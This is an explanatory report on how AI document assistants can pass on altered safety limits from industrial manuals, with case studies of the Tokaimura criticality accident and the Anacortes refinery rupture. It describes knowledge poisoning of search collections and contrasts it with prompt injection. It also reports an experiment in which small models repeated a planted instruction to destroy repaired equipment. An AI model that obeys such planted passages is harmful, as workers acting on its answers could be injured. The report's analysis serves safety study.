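# How AI Assistants Can Pass On Altered Safety Values from Industrial Procedure Manuals

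## How an AI assistant takes a safety value from a manual

A procedure manual tells industrial workers how to start, run, stop and repair their equipment. Some of the numbers in it are safety values, which are numbers that could hurt someone if they were wrong. Examples include a maximum pressure, the mass of a batch and the setting of an alarm. Workers have long looked up these values on paper or in a document database.

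Large sites have more documents than anyone can read. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, has about 9,000 procedures and 9 million stored documents, according to AJOT's *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) quotes Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant's operator PG&E, as saying that searching takes about 15,000 hours a year. Companies have therefore begun to give workers assistants built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to search their documents. A worker types a question in ordinary words and receives a short answer, often with a link to the source page.

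An AI assistant that takes a safety value from a manual can work as designed and still pass on a dangerous number if the manual is wrong. Someone will probably notice a gross error, but a plausible edit is harder to catch. A plausible edit is a deliberate or accidental change to a document that leaves a wrong value or step looking normal to a competent reader.

### From the calculation to the control panel

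A hypothetical pressure vessel has a relief valve that opens at 10 bar to let gas out before the pressure can damage the steel. A high-pressure alarm sounds at 8.5 bar. The operating procedure allows a maximum operating pressure of 8.0 bar. This maximum is a safe operating limit, the highest (or, for some variables, the lowest) value at which operators may run the plant. A safety margin is the distance between a permitted value and the value at which harm or a protective action begins. Here, the margin between the operating limit and the relief valve's opening pressure is 2 bar.

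An engineer calculates the 8.0 by taking the relief valve's setting and subtracting an allowance for inaccurate gauges, pressure swings and the time an operator needs to respond to an alarm. She keeps her reasoning in a calculation file. A colleague then copies the result into the operating procedure, usually without the reasoning.

The procedure then needs approval. At the Norwegian energy company Equinor, a chief engineer is responsible for the governing documents in each technical domain, delegates the writing to leading advisors and approves the final text, according to *Shall be machined*, by Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues. Once approved, the procedure becomes a controlled document with an owner, a revision number and an approval record, and workers may use only the current revision. Anyone who later wants to change a limit has to go through management of change, the plant's formal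 review and approval process for changes to equipment, materials, limits or procedures. Many hazardous plants in the United States are legally required to have this process.

An indexing program then cuts the approved file into passages, often a paragraph or a table each, and stores them for searching. *Query Your Handbooks* (Karioui, Eleuch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about maintaining an industrial pump. Preparing the manual involves extracting the tables, storing page references, passing technical drawings to a model that can read images, and dividing the manual into chapters. In the vessel's case, the operating limit ends up in one passage and the alarm setting in another, perhaps from a different document.

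A worker asks how high the pressure in the vessel may go. The search program fetches the passages that best match the question and pastes them into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The model writes that the maximum operating pressure is 8.0 bar and adds a link, and the worker adjusts the pressure controller. Using a language model to answer from fetched passages in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

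Suppose somebody changes the 8.0 in the procedure to 9.0. Every later step runs as before, but the answer is now 9.0 bar. A worker who follows the link finds 9.0 on the page and takes it for confirmation. The margin to the relief valve has shrunk from 2 bar to 1, so a pressure surge half as large will open the valve. Yet the new figure has the right unit and the right number of decimals, and it is still below 10 bar.

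The only sign that the limit of 9.0 is wrong is that it is higher than the alarm setting of 8.5, so a vessel running at that limit would be in constant alarm. Readers will notice this only if they see both numbers, and the search may have retrieved just one. An operator who hears the alarm could conclude that the alarm setting is wrong, because the manual and the assistant give the same limit.

To check the 9.0, someone would need either its provenance or an independent record. Provenance is the record of where a value came from, who approved it and which revision it belongs to. An independent record is a second source that wasn't copied from the first, such as an equipment nameplate or a relief-valve data sheet. Someone could confirm the relief valve's 10 bar from the data sheet but couldn't work out the 8.0 from it alone, because the allowances behind the 8.0 exist only in the engineer's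 calculation.

### What the search step measures

The search step in RAG ranks passages by how well they match a question. One common method, BM25, counts shared words. It gives each passage this score, summed over every word w in the question:

IDF(w) × f(w) × (k + 1) / ( f(w) + k × (1 − b + b × L/A) )

Here f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage, and IDF(w) is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the whole collection. L is the length of the passage, A is the average passage length, and k and b are constants. Damarla and Zhu (2026) set k to 1.5 and b to 0.75 in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*. The sum includes only words in the question. The worker's question contains "pressure" and "vessel" but neither "8.0" nor "9.0", so replacing one figure with the other does not change the passage's score.

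Semantic search compares meanings instead of words. It relies on embeddings, which Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation's first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon* describes as converting sentences into numerical representations that capture their meaning. Each text becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector. A common measure of how close a passage is to a question is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Two sentences that differ in a single digit share a subject and almost all their words, so their vectors usually lie close together. Changing the digit may raise or lower the score slightly, but that difference does not depend on which figure is right for this vessel.

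An experiment by Damarla and Zhu gives some idea of how far similarity can stand in for correctness. They used search methods, without a language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about which sensor readings go with which machine failures. Each answer option earned points for resembling past options marked correct and lost points for resembling those marked incorrect. The best method, a mixture of keyword and semantic search, got 392 of 534 questions right, or 73%. Its accuracy fell to 29% on a version of the test with changes such as shuffled options and rewritten questions. These percentages do not carry over to manuals, because diagnosing machines is a different task from looking up a limit. But the method used records labeled right or wrong, an advantage that a plant's search program lacks because passages in a procedure manual have no such labels.

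If the search step cannot catch the altered number, the language model might. A conflict between the document and the model's prior answer, which is the answer it would give from its training alone, could in principle raise a warning. Garigliotti and colleagues put the same questions to models with and without a passage from Equinor's documents. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano was asked what should be done with surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil. Without the passage, it recommended cleaning, inspection and protection against corrosion. With the passage, it answered that the surfaces should be machined, which is the company's requirement. The passage itself used "shall", which marks an obligation in Equinor's vocabulary, while "should" marks only a recommendation. The model was right to give up its prior answer here, because general training cannot supply a company's internal rules.

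The same readiness can lead an assistant to repeat harmful instructions. Garigliotti and colleagues also wrote a passage that required engineers to destroy any device they had just repaired, along with the tools they had used. GPT-4.1-nano repeated this as advice, and the newer GPT-5-nano behaved in much the same way. Both models are small, and a single absurd passage is little evidence of how often larger ones would fail. The vessel is in one respect a harder test, because any model has reason to doubt an order to destroy repaired equipment, but nothing in its general training favours 8.0 over 9.0 for one particular vessel.

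An AI assistant that answers without documents can also give wrong safety values. Language models pressed for details such as thermal-hydraulic safety margins "tend to hallucinate", or make up answers, according to a researcher quoted in Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026). The university's own tool, RADIANT-LLM, cites a source name and page number for its output. An engineer can then find the page quickly, but this helps only if the page itself is correct.

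### How a wrong value gets in

The altered value of 9.0 bar can enter the vessel's procedure by several routes, which leave different traces. In one, a shift crew finds that production goes faster at 9.0 bar, types the figure into its own copy of the procedure without any review, and saves the copy where the indexing program picks it up. Over years, small unreviewed changes like this produce procedure drift, in which actual practice or the written procedure gradually departs from what the safety analysis assumed.

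The number can also be wrong from the start. If the engineer overlooked a source of pressure surges and the reviewers missed it too, the 9.0 is wrong even though its provenance is complete, with a proper revision number and every required signature.

Someone may alter the figure on purpose. An attacker can plant or alter documents in the collection an assistant searches so that it gives a wrong answer the attacker has chosen. Security researchers call this knowledge poisoning and have measured how often it works.

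An assistant can take a wrong value from an old revision without anyone intending harm. Perhaps 9.0 was correct when the vessel had a relief valve set at 11 bar. The plant then fitted the present valve and issued a revision with 8.0, but the old file stayed in the search index, where it matches the worker's question as well as the new one. Picking the newest file does not always solve this. Garigliotti and colleagues point out that continual updating can leave different parts of Equinor under different rules. An oil platform might not have adopted a new way of working because the required type of valve does not fit its other equipment, so the right revision for a worker there may be an older one.

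Finally, a language model may introduce the error while editing the document. For example, an engineer asks a model to shorten or reformat the procedure, the model changes 8.0 to 9.0, and nobody compares the two versions line by line. If a hurried approver then signs the new version, the copying error will have the same paperwork as a deliberate change.

All of these differ from an assistant misreading a correct page. The Markup notes that the summaries at Diablo Canyon could contain incorrect information but would not alter the instructions in the underlying documents. A worker can catch a bad summary by opening the original, but after a plausible edit, the original itself contains the error.

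The edit also differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command to AI systems in a document, such as an order to ignore pressure limits. A filter can look for such commands. The sentence "The maximum operating pressure is 9.0 bar" gives a false limit where a manual would normally give the true one. It contains no command for a filter to find, and a model that ignores every instruction in its documents will still repeat it.

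### Assistants already at work in industry

The US nuclear industry has publicly gone furthest in adopting AI assistants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reported that the startup Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to the US reactor fleet in August 2026, after a six-month pilot. NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and searches records of past operating experience. Its material includes corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), and three industry bodies helped develop and validate it. The company's Neutron platform is closer to the vessel example because it connects to a single station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Slashdot's *How the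 US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted.

Zawalick called Diablo Canyon's system a "copilot" and explicitly not a "decision-maker", and IEEE Spectrum found that the nuclear language models provide information to humans and are kept away from plant operations. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that faster document search carries little risk, because workers can return to their old way of searching if the AI finds nothing. That fallback helps when a document is missing, but a worker who is confidently told 9.0 has no reason to search again. The worker can also act on that answer at the controls, even though the software has no access to them.

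Oil and gas workers use similar tools. Garigliotti and colleagues report that Equinor's employees already ask internal assistants questions as part of their work. The company's rules cover matters such as the pressure tolerance of a blowout preventer, the equipment that seals an oil well in an emergency.

*A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (Singh, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a training assistant built on US safety regulations and machine makers' manuals. The team tested 24 combinations of search method and model on questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a collaborative robot. The best combination reached 86.66% accuracy, at about ten seconds and half a US cent per question. Roughly one answer in seven or eight therefore fell short, even though the team had selected the documents itself. Any errors in the documents would add to this.

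Some plant owners are testing systems with more autonomy. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), a company announcement in Hydrocarbon Processing, describes a control platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions, with a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The platform is a control system rather than a tool for reading manuals, but a system of this type could send a wrong limit to the equipment before any worker had read it. Damarla and Zhu, summarizing other research, consider language models in control rooms better suited for now to a backup role than to running the plant directly.

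No documented industrial accident has been found so far in which an assistant passed on an altered safety value from a manual and somebody acted on it. Garigliotti and colleagues warn that bad answers offshore could contribute to serious accidents, massive oil spills and deaths, but describe no such event. Accident databases may still contain one, and an investigator who finds a wrong setting might never ask whether the worker got it from a chatbot. For now, the evidence comes from accidents in which people relied on a wrong procedure or limit without any AI involved and, separately, from experiments in which models repeated or introduced wrong information.

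## Tokaimura, 1999: a nuclear fuel plant rewrites its own procedure

On 30 September 1999, three workers in the Japanese village of Tokaimura accidentally started a nuclear chain reaction while mixing a uranium solution in a steel tank. Two of them died. Their employer, JCO, converted uranium into forms that fuel makers could use. Over several years, without asking the regulator, the company had changed how its staff did this work and had written some of the changes into its operating manual. Anyone who looked up the mixing step in the manual would have found unlicensed instructions in what looked like an ordinary controlled document.

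### Limiting the mass and the shape

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, or fission, and release two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape from the vessel or end up in atoms that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it sustains itself, a state engineers call criticality, and above 1 it grows. A plant can keep k below 1 by limiting how much uranium sits in one place. It can also use vessels so narrow that enough neutrons escape through the walls to keep k below 1, however much uranium the vessels hold. Clefs CEA's *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001) calls this "safe geometry".

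JCO's license relied on both methods. Most of the company's uranium contained no more than 5% uranium-235, but an occasional order for an experimental reactor called Joyo required 18.8%. For uranium enriched to between 16 and 20%, the license allowed at most 2.4 kg in a batch. The fullest account of the accident, by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (原子力安全委員会), in *ウラン加工工場臨界事故調査委員会報告* (1999), traces this figure to an American safety guide of 1961. The smallest mass that could theoretically go critical was about 5.5 kg, and a safety factor of 2.3 brought it down to the limit:

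5.5 kg ÷ 2.3 ≈ 2.4 kg

The shape limit for cylinders was a diameter of 175 mm. A long cylinder of diameter D has a side wall area of 4/D per unit of volume, so neutrons escape more easily through the wall of a narrow one. At 175 mm, the ratio is about 23 square meters per cubic meter of solution. The tank in which the accident happened was 450 mm wide, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999). At that width, the ratio is about 9.

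In the approved process, a worker weighed one batch of uranium oxide powder and dissolved it in nitric acid in a narrow column. The solution passed through further narrow columns, where a solvent removed impurities, and then into a precipitation tank, where ammonia turned the uranium back into a solid. Heating the solid gave purified powder. The customer wanted a liquid, so workers then dissolved the powder again.

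The precipitation tank's shape did not prevent a nuclear chain reaction. JCO told investigators that the shape had to suit stirring and crystal growth, which determined the quality of the powder. The only safeguard was the 2.4 kg batch limit. To enforce it, workers had to process one batch at a time from dissolving through precipitation, weigh each batch at the start, and check its concentration and volume again before it entered the tank.

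The tank's volume happened to provide some extra protection. Solution normally arrived at 45 grams of uranium per liter, so one batch filled 53 liters and a second would not fit in the tank, which held about 100 liters. But the liquid product contained about 370 grams per liter, so a batch took up only 6.5 liters and the tank had room for fifteen.

### What each change removed

JCO first departed from the license on its first order for liquid, which it began in November 1986. Staff used the approved dissolving column but started new batches before earlier ones had finished. In February 1988, according to operating records the Commission cites, they dissolved three more batches before batch 8801 had finished precipitating. Each batch was in its own vessel, but other batches were waiting upstream of the tank.

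The customer, a state corporation called PNC, also wanted the product in uniform lots of about 40 liters. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident* explains that a uniform lot needed only one quality test. Forty liters at 370 grams per liter contain 14.8 kg of uranium, which is more than six batches. The license application did not mention mixing batches. Workers at first used cross-blending, in which they filled ten 4-liter bottles and moved a tenth of each into each of ten others. JCO had calculated how far apart the bottles had to stand and marked their places.

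In January 1993 workers began doing the second dissolving in 10-liter stainless steel buckets. The Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site* reports that this took 30 minutes instead of three hours. A bucket holding a single batch stayed within the mass limit and could not go critical on its own. But the uranium was no longer confined to fixed pipework, so workers could carry it anywhere.

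In October 1995 workers began using buckets instead of the column for the first dissolving as well. They also stopped cross-blending and poured six or seven batches together into a storage column. About 15 kg of uranium could sit in this column without a chain reaction, but only because of the column's shape. The mass limit no longer protected against one at this step.

The storage column was awkward to use. Its outlet was about 10 cm above the floor, so workers had to ladle the product out, and mixing one lot took around 200 minutes. The precipitation tank had a mechanical stirrer and an opening wide enough for a funnel. For the September 1999 order, the crew decided to mix the lot in this tank. Two of the three workers had never done this job, and the third had only a few months' experience, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, NRC (2000).

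On 29 September the crew poured in four batches, or 9.6 kg. They added three more the next morning, and at about 10:35, during the last one, the solution went critical. The tank then held about 16.6 kg, almost seven times its limit. The crew had passed the 2.4 kg limit with the second batch and 5.5 kg with the third, but the solution had not gone critical then because 5.5 kg is enough for criticality only under the most unfavorable conditions. The Commission estimates that this tank needed at least 14.4 kg. The 40 liters formed a squat pool about 25 cm deep, whereas in a column 175 mm wide they would have stood more than 1.6 meters high. A jacket of cooling water around the tank also reflected neutrons back into the solution.

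The reaction continued for about 20 hours, averaging little more than a kilowatt for most of that time. It stopped after JCO employees drained the water jacket. Clefs CEA reports that the two workers beside the tank died after three and seven months of intensive care. The authorities evacuated 161 people living within about 350 meters and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors. The regulator revoked JCO's license, and in 2003 a court fined the company one million yen and gave six of its officials suspended prison sentences.

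### What the manual contained and who approved it

Accounts of the accident give different dates for the changes, partly because some use the date a practice began and others use the date of the paperwork. The dates of first use below come from the Commission, which had the regulator's interviews and JCO's operating records. Nuke Info Tokyo's *JCO Criticality Accident* also gives 1993 for the buckets and 1995 for the storage column.

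| Practice | First used | In the manual of October 1997? |
|---|---|---|
| Several batches in progress at once | 1986–88 | The one-batch rule is missing |
| Buckets for the second dissolving | January 1993 | Yes |
| Buckets for the first dissolving | October 1995 | Yes |
| Six or seven batches mixed in the storage column | October 1995 | Yes |
| Mixing in the precipitation tank | September 1999 | No |

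*U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-Mura, Japan*, an American delegation's account sent to the NRC by Richardson (2000), dates the first use of buckets to 1986. However, the delegation visited less than three weeks after the accident, and the Commission later found that JCO had still used the dissolving column in 1986. The written procedure is harder to date. IAEA inspectors reported a change to the work procedure in November 1996, while the manual in force at the time of the accident was dated 27 October 1997. In one passage, the Commission says the storage-column step was already part of a written procedure for the 1995 campaign, so the 1997 manual probably replaced an earlier version.

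JCO's internal standard for criticality control still required workers to take one batch at a time from dissolving to precipitation, but the manual and the work instructions, which the crew actually used, omitted this rule.

Sources disagree about who inside JCO approved the changes. According to the NRC, the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the rewritten procedure and the safety management division did not. Clefs CEA reports that the safety group approved both uses of the buckets. A meeting on 8 September 1995 may explain the disagreement. JCO's safety committee reviewed a survey of how practice differed from the license and accepted the survey's finding that the differences posed no criticality problem. The company then kept two sets of minutes, one of which left out this item. The committee could therefore have accepted the practices in 1995 without the safety division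 signing the manual, since JCO's own rules did not require that signature.

The company never submitted the manual to the regulator. "We knew if we asked for formal approval, we would not get it," JCO's head of manufacturing told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times. He was talking about toxic fumes from the buckets. The regulator had little chance of finding out for itself because its compliance surveys of the plant stopped after 1992. An official visited the building three times after April 1998, but it was idle each time.

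Mixing in the precipitation tank violated both the approved procedure and the company's own operation manual, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the official English version. JCO believes that the crew's leader asked a colleague about the plan during the lunch break on 29 September. The colleague, who held a nuclear fuel license but was not in the crew's chain of command, agreed to it. According to Kobayashi and Tamura's *Accident caused due to a critical phenomenon of nuclear fission*, he had misunderstood how enriched the uranium was. The crew planned to mix an amount close to the 16 kg mass limit for the 5% uranium that JCO usually handled, but that limit did not apply to the uranium they were using.

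### Theories of procedure drift

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described comparable changes in other organizations. He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers push it away from unacceptable workload, so practice tends to move towards accidents. Rasmussen added that layers of protection can hide this movement, because losing one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

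JCO was under both kinds of pressure. Its sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20, according to *An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident* by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues. The workers disliked the storage column and wanted to finish early so that newcomers could start their training at the first step. Rasmussen's point about layers also applies, since the column's shape hid the loss of the mass limit.

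The idea of gradual migration fits less well. Shimegi's *核燃料加工施設(JCO)の安全性に関する一側面* plots how much uranium workers handled together in each campaign. The amount stayed at one batch through the 1993 campaign and jumped to about seven in 1995. JCO went from 2.4 kg past both the limit and the minimum critical mass in a single step, rather than increasing to 3 kg and then 4. This measure misses some earlier changes, such as the overlapping batches of 1988.

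The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals of its booster rockets. After each safe return they accepted a little more damage, until they saw as normal what they had once seen as a warning. Tokaimura's workers reasoned similarly. They told investigators that about 16 kg had gone into the storage column in 1995 and 1996 without trouble, so the same amount should be safe in the precipitation tank. The idea fits JCO's managers less well. Vaughan's engineers believed they were following the rules and recorded their reasons, whereas JCO kept a second set of minutes, which shows that its managers knew outsiders would object.

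Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook used the term practical drift for the slow separation of local practice from written rules. Each group adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that the others still follow the originals, and the mismatch becomes dangerous when the groups have to rely on one another. This describes the regulator's position well, since it trusted a license that JCO no longer followed. It may also describe the lunchtime conversation, if the colleague assumed that the crew was doing its usual work. But in Snook's case the written rules stayed the same while practice changed, much as they did at the Texas City refinery before its explosion in 2005. JCO's manual changed along with practice, so an auditor who compared the buckets and the storage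 column with the manual in 1998 would have found that they agreed.

In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker argued that organizations fail through a series of small decisions, each reasonable to the people who make it with limited money and information. The bodies that should control the risk often contribute to this, as JCO's safety committee did in 1995 and PNC did when it asked for 40-liter lots that the license did not cover. The Japanese engineer Kazuo Furuta made a similar argument about Tokaimura. In a passage quoted by Fujino (藤野, 2002) in *もうひとつの連鎖反応*, he wrote that decisions that look harmless and unrelated can build up to a disaster, and warned that blaming a wicked company and lazy workers would miss the real lesson. However, the last decision was a major one that removed the only remaining barrier at the mixing step in a single day.

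### Objections to the idea of drift

Critics object that drift is easy to see only in hindsight. Psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An investigator who starts from an accident can nearly always find earlier changes that seem to lead to it. Investigators rarely examine plants that made similar changes without an accident, so nobody knows how often drift ends harmlessly. The objection only partly applies to Tokaimura. JCO's committee had a list of the departures from the license four years before the accident, so it did not need hindsight to see them. The danger was harder to recognize, because neither the buckets nor the storage column had caused a chain reaction.

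A second objection is that local adaptation often keeps work safe. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, has argued that things usually go right because people adjust to conditions that procedure writers did not foresee. James Reason, whose work Shimegi applies to JCO, made the related point that a process looks stable from outside because people keep compensating for changes within it. JCO's approved process did need some adjustment, since a batch of the liquid product filled less than a sixth of the dissolving column. The Commission warned that limits with too much margin can weaken workers' respect for them, and it wanted companies to encourage suggestions from staff, provided that someone checks each one against the license.

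Cross-blending shows that an unlicensed adaptation can be done carefully. The license covered neither the ten bottles nor mixing in the precipitation tank. JCO had calculated and marked out a safe arrangement for the bottles, but the only support for using the tank was a colleague's assurance. Checking whether a step departs from the written rules is therefore a poor way to judge its danger unless someone also works out how the step affects the remaining protection.

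### What an assistant could have detected

If JCO's crew had been able to question a present-day RAG assistant with only the 1997 manual in its library, the assistant would have explained how to dissolve uranium in buckets and mix six or seven batches in the storage column. The instructions came from the current revision, and nothing on the page would have shown that the regulator had never seen them.

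An assistant could have given a more dangerous answer to a short question. If a worker asked how much uranium he could mix at once, "six or seven batches" would match the manual but leave out the vessel that made that amount safe. The crew made the same mistake without any software when it used the column's amount in the tank.

With more documents, the assistant could have found conflicts. JCO's safety rules set a limit of 2.4 kg, and seven batches of that size total 16.8 kg. If a search had retrieved both passages, a model could have done the multiplication and reported the difference. Staff might well have dismissed the warning, since the safety committee had already accepted the practice and the column's shape did prevent criticality. Comparing the manual with the standard for criticality control would have shown that the one-batch rule was missing. The license documents would have been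 the best independent record, because they included neither the buckets nor the mixing step.

A check of the approval record might have found nothing wrong, because JCO did not require its safety managers to sign. An assistant could have seen the committee's discussion only if it had the internal set of minutes. No review of the documents could have revealed the plan to mix in the precipitation tank, because none of them described it.

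The assistant would have had its best chance if the crew's leader had asked it about the tank before he started. The manual named a different vessel for mixing, and the safety rules limited the tank to 2.4 kg. To answer correctly, the assistant would have had to find out that the uranium was 18.8% enriched and ignore the 16 kg limit for the plant's usual material, which the licensed colleague apparently failed to do.

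## Anacortes, 2010: an official limit that was itself wrong

Comparing JCO's manual with its license would have exposed the changes, but at an oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington, nobody had altered the limit. Between 1990 and 2008, corrosion specialists repeatedly compared the refinery's heat exchangers with the industry's published limit for hot steel in contact with hydrogen and never identified a danger in the one that later failed. That exchanger burst shortly after midnight on 2 April 2010, and seven workers died of their burns.

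### A rupture within the written limits

The refinery belonged to Tesoro, which had bought it from Shell in 1998. The exchanger was part of a unit that uses hydrogen to remove sulfur from naphtha, a light part of crude oil that goes into gasoline. The unit had two rows of three exchangers, A-B-C and D-E-F. In each row, hot fluid from the reactor flowed through the exchangers' outer shells and warmed the fresh naphtha in the tubes inside. Exchanger E burst while workers were restarting row A-B-C after cleaning. The main account of the accident is *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger (Seven Fatalities)* (2014), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. It concluded that the escaping hydrogen and naphtha were above 500 °F (260 °C) and probably ignited on contact with air.

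The operators had stayed within the equipment's limits. The shell's design temperature was 650 °F, and no reading in the process data exceeded that before the rupture. The relief valve did not open, and it worked at the correct pressure when investigators tested it afterwards. The Board ruled out improper operation as a cause.

The startup procedure called for one outside operator, but seven people were at the exchangers. The Board attributes this to hard-to-turn valves and to leaks, which crews had come to expect at startup and held back with steam. Tesoro's own investigation, *Naphtha Hydrotreater E-6600E Failure* (2011), attributes the extra people to training.

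### How hydrogen weakens hot steel

Steel gets much of its strength from a small amount of carbon. When hydrogen touches hot steel, some of its molecules split into single atoms, which are small enough to move through the metal. Inside, the hydrogen combines with carbon to form methane:

C + 4H → CH₄

Methane molecules are too large to escape the steel. The gas collects until its pressure opens fissures, which join into cracks. Meanwhile, the steel weakens as it loses carbon. Engineers call this process high-temperature hydrogen attack. It can take years, and inspectors easily miss the early fissures because they are microscopic.

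Metallurgists found such damage beside the welds of exchanger E and its twin, B. One crack in B ran more than halfway around the shell and more than a third of the way through the wall. Welding leaves stress in the nearby steel. A manufacturer can reduce this stress by heating and cooling the finished joint in a controlled way, but the construction code did not require this treatment for these shells, and their welds had not received it. The experts who reviewed the laboratory results for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board named hydrogen attack as the likely cause, though other mechanisms may have contributed.

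### What the Nelson curves tell an engineer

In 1949 George Nelson drew a graph to help engineers choose steels that would resist hydrogen attack. One axis gives the temperature and the other the hydrogen partial pressure, which is the part of the total pressure that comes from hydrogen:

hydrogen partial pressure = total pressure × hydrogen's share of the gas molecules

If a gas at 500 psia (pounds per square inch, measured from a vacuum) is half hydrogen, its hydrogen partial pressure is 250 psia.

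Each type of steel has its own curve on the graph. An engineer marks the point for the equipment's temperature and hydrogen pressure. According to the graph, attack is possible only if that point is above the steel's curve. Plain carbon steel has the lowest curve, while steels containing chromium and molybdenum tolerate hotter conditions. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, has published the curves in a standard called RP 941 since 1970. Refineries use them as safe operating limits.

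The curves are based mainly on experience. Companies voluntarily report damage to API, which draws each curve below the reported failures. Nobody found Nelson's original data after his death. The reporting form has fields for average and maximum temperatures but only one for hydrogen pressure, although conditions can vary widely over decades. An unreported failure cannot change the curve, and the Board notes that Tesoro never formally reported this one. An area of the graph with no failures may therefore be safe or just lack reports.

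API defended its evidence in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Public Comments*, citing 33 references and a 300-page technical report. The Board answered that nearly all the data behind the carbon-steel curve in the disputed region, above 400 °F, were private communications to API. The graph omits some factors that affect hydrogen attack, including stress and time in service.

### Design figures in place of measurements

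To use the curve, engineers needed to know the conditions inside exchangers B and E. The refinery had no thermometers between the exchangers, so the reviewers relied mainly on design figures. These put the temperature where the hot fluid entered B and E at 504 °F (262 °C), and the hydrogen partial pressure at 291 psia (20 bar). Both figures dated from about 1970, when the unit was designed for 24,800 barrels a day, but by 2010 its capacity was 40,550 barrels a day.

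The temperature also changed as deposits built up inside the tubes. Dirty tubes in A and D took less heat out of the reactor fluid, so it was hotter when it reached B and E. Crews had to clean the exchangers about every six months. In 1999 the reviewers wrote that controlling hydrogen attack requires knowing the actual operating conditions, but they did not ask for thermometers or a calculation to find them.

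Other records contained different numbers, as Tesoro's investigators later found:

| Record | Temperature at B or E | Hydrogen partial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Design manual, 1970 | 504 °F | 291 psia |
| Corrosion reviews, 1990 and 1993 | – | 450 psia |
| One surface reading, 1998 | 455 °F | – |
| Engineering study, 2003 | – | 232 psia |
| Nine surface readings, 2004 and 2006 | 522–565 °F | – |
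| Corrosion review, 2008 | 500 °F | 240 psia |

The nine high readings came from technicians who were measuring the steel's thickness and needed the temperature only to correct their results. Tesoro's investigators found no evidence that the engineers assessing hydrogen attack could see those readings.

The refinery's inspection rule also depended on the missing measurements. It required regular temperature records for equipment operating within 25 °F or 25 psia of the curve, but engineers could not tell whether an exchanger was that close without measuring it. According to the Board, stainless steel covered only the hottest of the four sections of each shell, but the reviewers believed it covered the whole inside of B and E. Nobody ever inspected either exchanger for hydrogen attack.

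### Was the curve wrong?

The Board estimated the missing temperatures with a computer model. It used the model to reconstruct ten days of operation between 2007 and 2010, adjusting the assumed deposits until the modeled temperatures at the exchanger outlets matched the refinery's records. The average error was 2.5%.

In the model, the stainless-lined section sometimes operated above the carbon-steel curve. That section had no damage, probably because the lining protected it. The weld next to it, where the shell tore, operated just below the curve. At the cold end, a weld that also showed hydrogen attack operated 70 to 120 °F (39 to 67 °C) below the curve. The Board concluded that engineers could not rely on the curve to prevent failures.

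API objected that the result depended heavily on where the deposits were. It modeled a similar unit and found that placing all the deposits in the first exchanger made the fluid entering the second one 80 to 100 °F hotter. Ten days of data could also miss hotter periods in earlier decades. If exchanger E had run above the curve, the curve would have correctly indicated the danger, and the problem would have been the missing measurements. Tesoro's investigators could not determine whether it had run above or below the curve.

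The Board replied that it had also tried assuming all the deposits were in the first exchanger. The torn weld then moved above the curve, but the damaged weld at the cold end stayed well below it. This answers the point about deposits well, but it cannot rule out hotter periods before 2007. Failures elsewhere strengthen the case against the curve. According to a safety alert from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the 2016 edition of RP 941 lists 13 new failures below the old carbon-steel curve.

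### What the 2016 edition changed

The eighth edition of the American Petroleum Institute's *Steels for Hydrogen Service at Elevated Temperatures and Pressures in Petroleum Refineries* (2016) added a lower curve for carbon steel with welds that had not been heat-treated. The institute drew the curve below the 13 failures.

The Board had asked for more, including binding minimum requirements, safer steels wherever feasible, and checks of actual operating conditions. It also wanted a ban on carbon steel above 400 °F and 50 psia of hydrogen (204 °C and 3.4 bar). API called a flat limit at 400 °F unscientific, because hydrogen attack gets worse as temperature and pressure rise together. The new edition added two requirements worded with "shall", but they concern how to heat-treat steel.

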